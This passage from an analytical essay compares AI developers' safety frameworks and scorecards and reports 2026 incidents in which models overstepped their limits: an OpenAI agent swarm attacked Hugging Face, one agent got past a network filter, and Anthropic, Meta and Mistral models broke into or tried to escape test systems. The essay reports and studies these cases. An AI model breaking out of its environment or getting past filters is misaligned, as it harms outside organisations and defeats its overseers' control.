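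They give Anthropic some credit for admitting that it can't fully trust its tests, but they also point out a contradiction. Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that it had left out no substantial threat, while leaving out highly persuasive AI because it didn't yet understand it well enough.

The reviewed frameworks date from December 2023 to March 2025, and all five companies have since revised theirs. Google DeepMind had added harmful manipulation by September 2025, going further than Anthropic on this point. Anthropic's Risk Reports also address part of the complaint, since they cover overall risk. The objection about undetected dangers is harder to answer, and a company that copied Anthropic's framework exactly would have had the same gap.

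Another objection is that a company can set an example without leading, as Amodei admits. He thinks the leading company can "pull others upward with more force" but also speeds up the field.

Anthropic's record suggests that a developer can influence its rivals rather well without having the best model. Anthropic was behind for both of its best examples of influence. When it published the first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was in the middle of its year at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. When Amodei promised embedded evaluators three years later, GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Anthropic's best model. METR, which had the idea for frameworks, doesn't build frontier models.

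Anthropic had to be an important competitor for rivals to copy its practices. OpenAI would probably have taken less notice of a small company, and METR needed some developer to go first. But these two cases give little support to the idea that Anthropic has to be in the lead.

OpenAI also set an example by publishing its perplexity figures in November. Amodei responded with friendly praise, which required nothing of Anthropic. If the race to the top works as he describes, Anthropic should feel as much pressure to publish its own figures as he wants OpenAI to feel about evaluators.

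### Scoring the developers

Independent scorecards show how far developers still differ, although each measures slightly different things. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that called in 2023 for a pause on training the largest models. For the Winter 2025 edition, FLI gathered public documents and sent eight companies a questionnaire. A panel of independent experts then graded the companies, none of which scored above C+. The grades were based on 35 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling superhuman AI.

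The next table sets those grades beside the number of METR's nine elements in each company's framework:

| Developer | METR's nine elements | FLI grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 9 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | C |
| Meta | 9 | D |
| xAI | 6 | D |
| Z.ai | No framework on METR's list | D |
| DeepSeek | No framework on METR's list | D |
| Alibaba | No framework on METR's list | D− |

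Meta's framework has as many of the elements METR looked for as Anthropic's, but the FLI panel gave Meta a much lower grade. METR only recorded whether each element was present, while the panel judged the quality of a company's practices across all six areas. A company can therefore copy a framework's form and still look much less careful to experts.

FLI's grades have weaknesses too. A company with good unpublished safeguards may score badly, and one that writes excellent policies may score well before it has had to follow them. Averaging can also hide the worst failures. If the six areas counted equally, a company with a B in five of them and an F for its plans to control superhuman AI would still average about a C+. No company got above a D for those plans. FLI also campaigns for tighter limits on AI, so a reader who thinks the danger is small may find its standards too strict. Their strictness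 matters less when comparing companies, because the same panel graded all of them.

The biggest problem with the grades is that the panel gave them before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and before either company let in embedded evaluators. Both companies' grades might be different now, and it isn't obvious which would have improved.

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models focuses more narrowly on how much developers disclose. Its *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic the point for explaining how it acquires training data. Anthropic had listed its sources in broad terms, including public web pages, paid contractors and users who had agreed to share their data. But a developer can describe its data fully and still train a dangerous model, so a transparency score is best read as measuring how well outsiders can check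 a company.

### Models that broke into other systems

In 2026, several developers reported that their models had reached outside systems without permission, mostly during tests of hacking ability. The main cases are these:

| Developer | What happened |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | A swarm of agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Other agents probed US government websites, and in September one got past a network filter |
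| Anthropic | Models broke into three organisations during tests that the company had set up wrongly. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September, according to Reuters |
| Meta | A model broke into another company during a test that Meta blamed on its contractor |
| Mistral | A model tried to go beyond its testing environment, but Mistral says it prevented this |

The attack on Hugging Face was probably the most serious incident, because of its scale. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Amodei calls the incidents elsewhere, including Anthropic's, similar but less severe. He has an interest in saying so, but he also wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the attack had happened to it.

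Google DeepMind and xAI are missing from the table, but this is weak evidence that their models behaved any better. A case becomes public only if someone gave a model the chance to misbehave, someone noticed, and someone told the public. The number of known incidents is therefore roughly

runs × rate of misbehaviour × share noticed × share disclosed

Suppose one developer gives its agents 100,000 test runs, and one in 10,000 breaks into something. It notices 80% of these cases and discloses them all, so the public hears of eight. A second developer does 20,000 runs, and its agents misbehave five times as often. It notices 40% of the cases and discloses half of those, so the public hears of two. The second developer looks four times safer although its agents are five times worse. (All these numbers are invented.)

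Even the leading companies may notice only a small share of such incidents. According to its August technical report, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. The earliest of Anthropic's three break-ins happened in April, at least three months before Anthropic announced them on 30 July. If companies with large safety teams can miss such incidents or take months to report them, companies that look less hard may never discover theirs.

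Disclosures often come in waves. ITPro writes that the attack on Hugging Face led to a series of similar admissions, including one about an Australian government website. Companies may have searched their old records after seeing what had happened to OpenAI, or they may have found it easier to admit an incident once a rival had admitted a worse one. Either way, the cluster of reports that summer doesn't show that models started misbehaving in July.

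The definition of an incident matters as well. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control". This figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's four, because California is trying to win a case and may be counting much smaller events, while Anthropic's four are those it chose to announce. If the state's allegations hold up, they will be good evidence about OpenAI's conduct but not about how it compares with developers that nobody has sued.

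In a fairer comparison, the same outsiders would run the same test on each developer's models and publish the rates of misbehaviour. Embedded evaluators, whom Amodei wanted to report incidents as well as test models, could also search internal records for cases that the company missed or kept quiet. Until then, scorecards that mark companies down for every incident they admit may do harm, because they give developers a reason to stop looking for incidents.

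### If good practice spreads, who leads matters less

Anthropic says that its example makes rivals safer, but it justifies pushing the frontier largely by claiming to be safer than they are. The more its example improves rivals' safety, the smaller that difference becomes and the weaker the justification.

The invented figures from the break-even rule illustrate this effect. They put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if an ordinary developer leads and 10% if the careful one does. If the careful developer's example lowers its rivals' risk by two percentage points, raising its chance of leading from 30% to 40% cuts the overall risk by 0.8 points. If its example lowers their risk by eight points, the same increase cuts the overall risk by only 0.2 points. But the benefit of joining with a 30% chance of leading, before counting acceleration, rises from 4.4 points to 8.6. A developer that is good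 at setting an example therefore has a strong reason to take part, but little reason to try to improve its chance of leading.

Anthropic could reply that rivals have copied only the easy parts, so it still matters a great deal who leads. The record partly supports this, because OpenAI's assessors have less access than Anthropic's and no rival has copied Anthropic's plan to afford a pause. But Anthropic would then be conceding that the race to the top has had the least effect on the practices with the highest stakes. This defence also adds to the incentive Zarkesh described, because it gives Anthropic a reason to overlook good practice that its rivals do adopt.

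The answer also depends on which rival would lead instead. FLI grades Anthropic and OpenAI about the same, with Google DeepMind slightly behind and Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers much further back. If those grades are roughly right, Anthropic could let OpenAI or Google overtake it while reducing safety fairly little, and could use the time to do more testing. It would have more reason to worry about losing its place to xAI or DeepSeek, but in August both were more than eight points behind it on the Epoch index.
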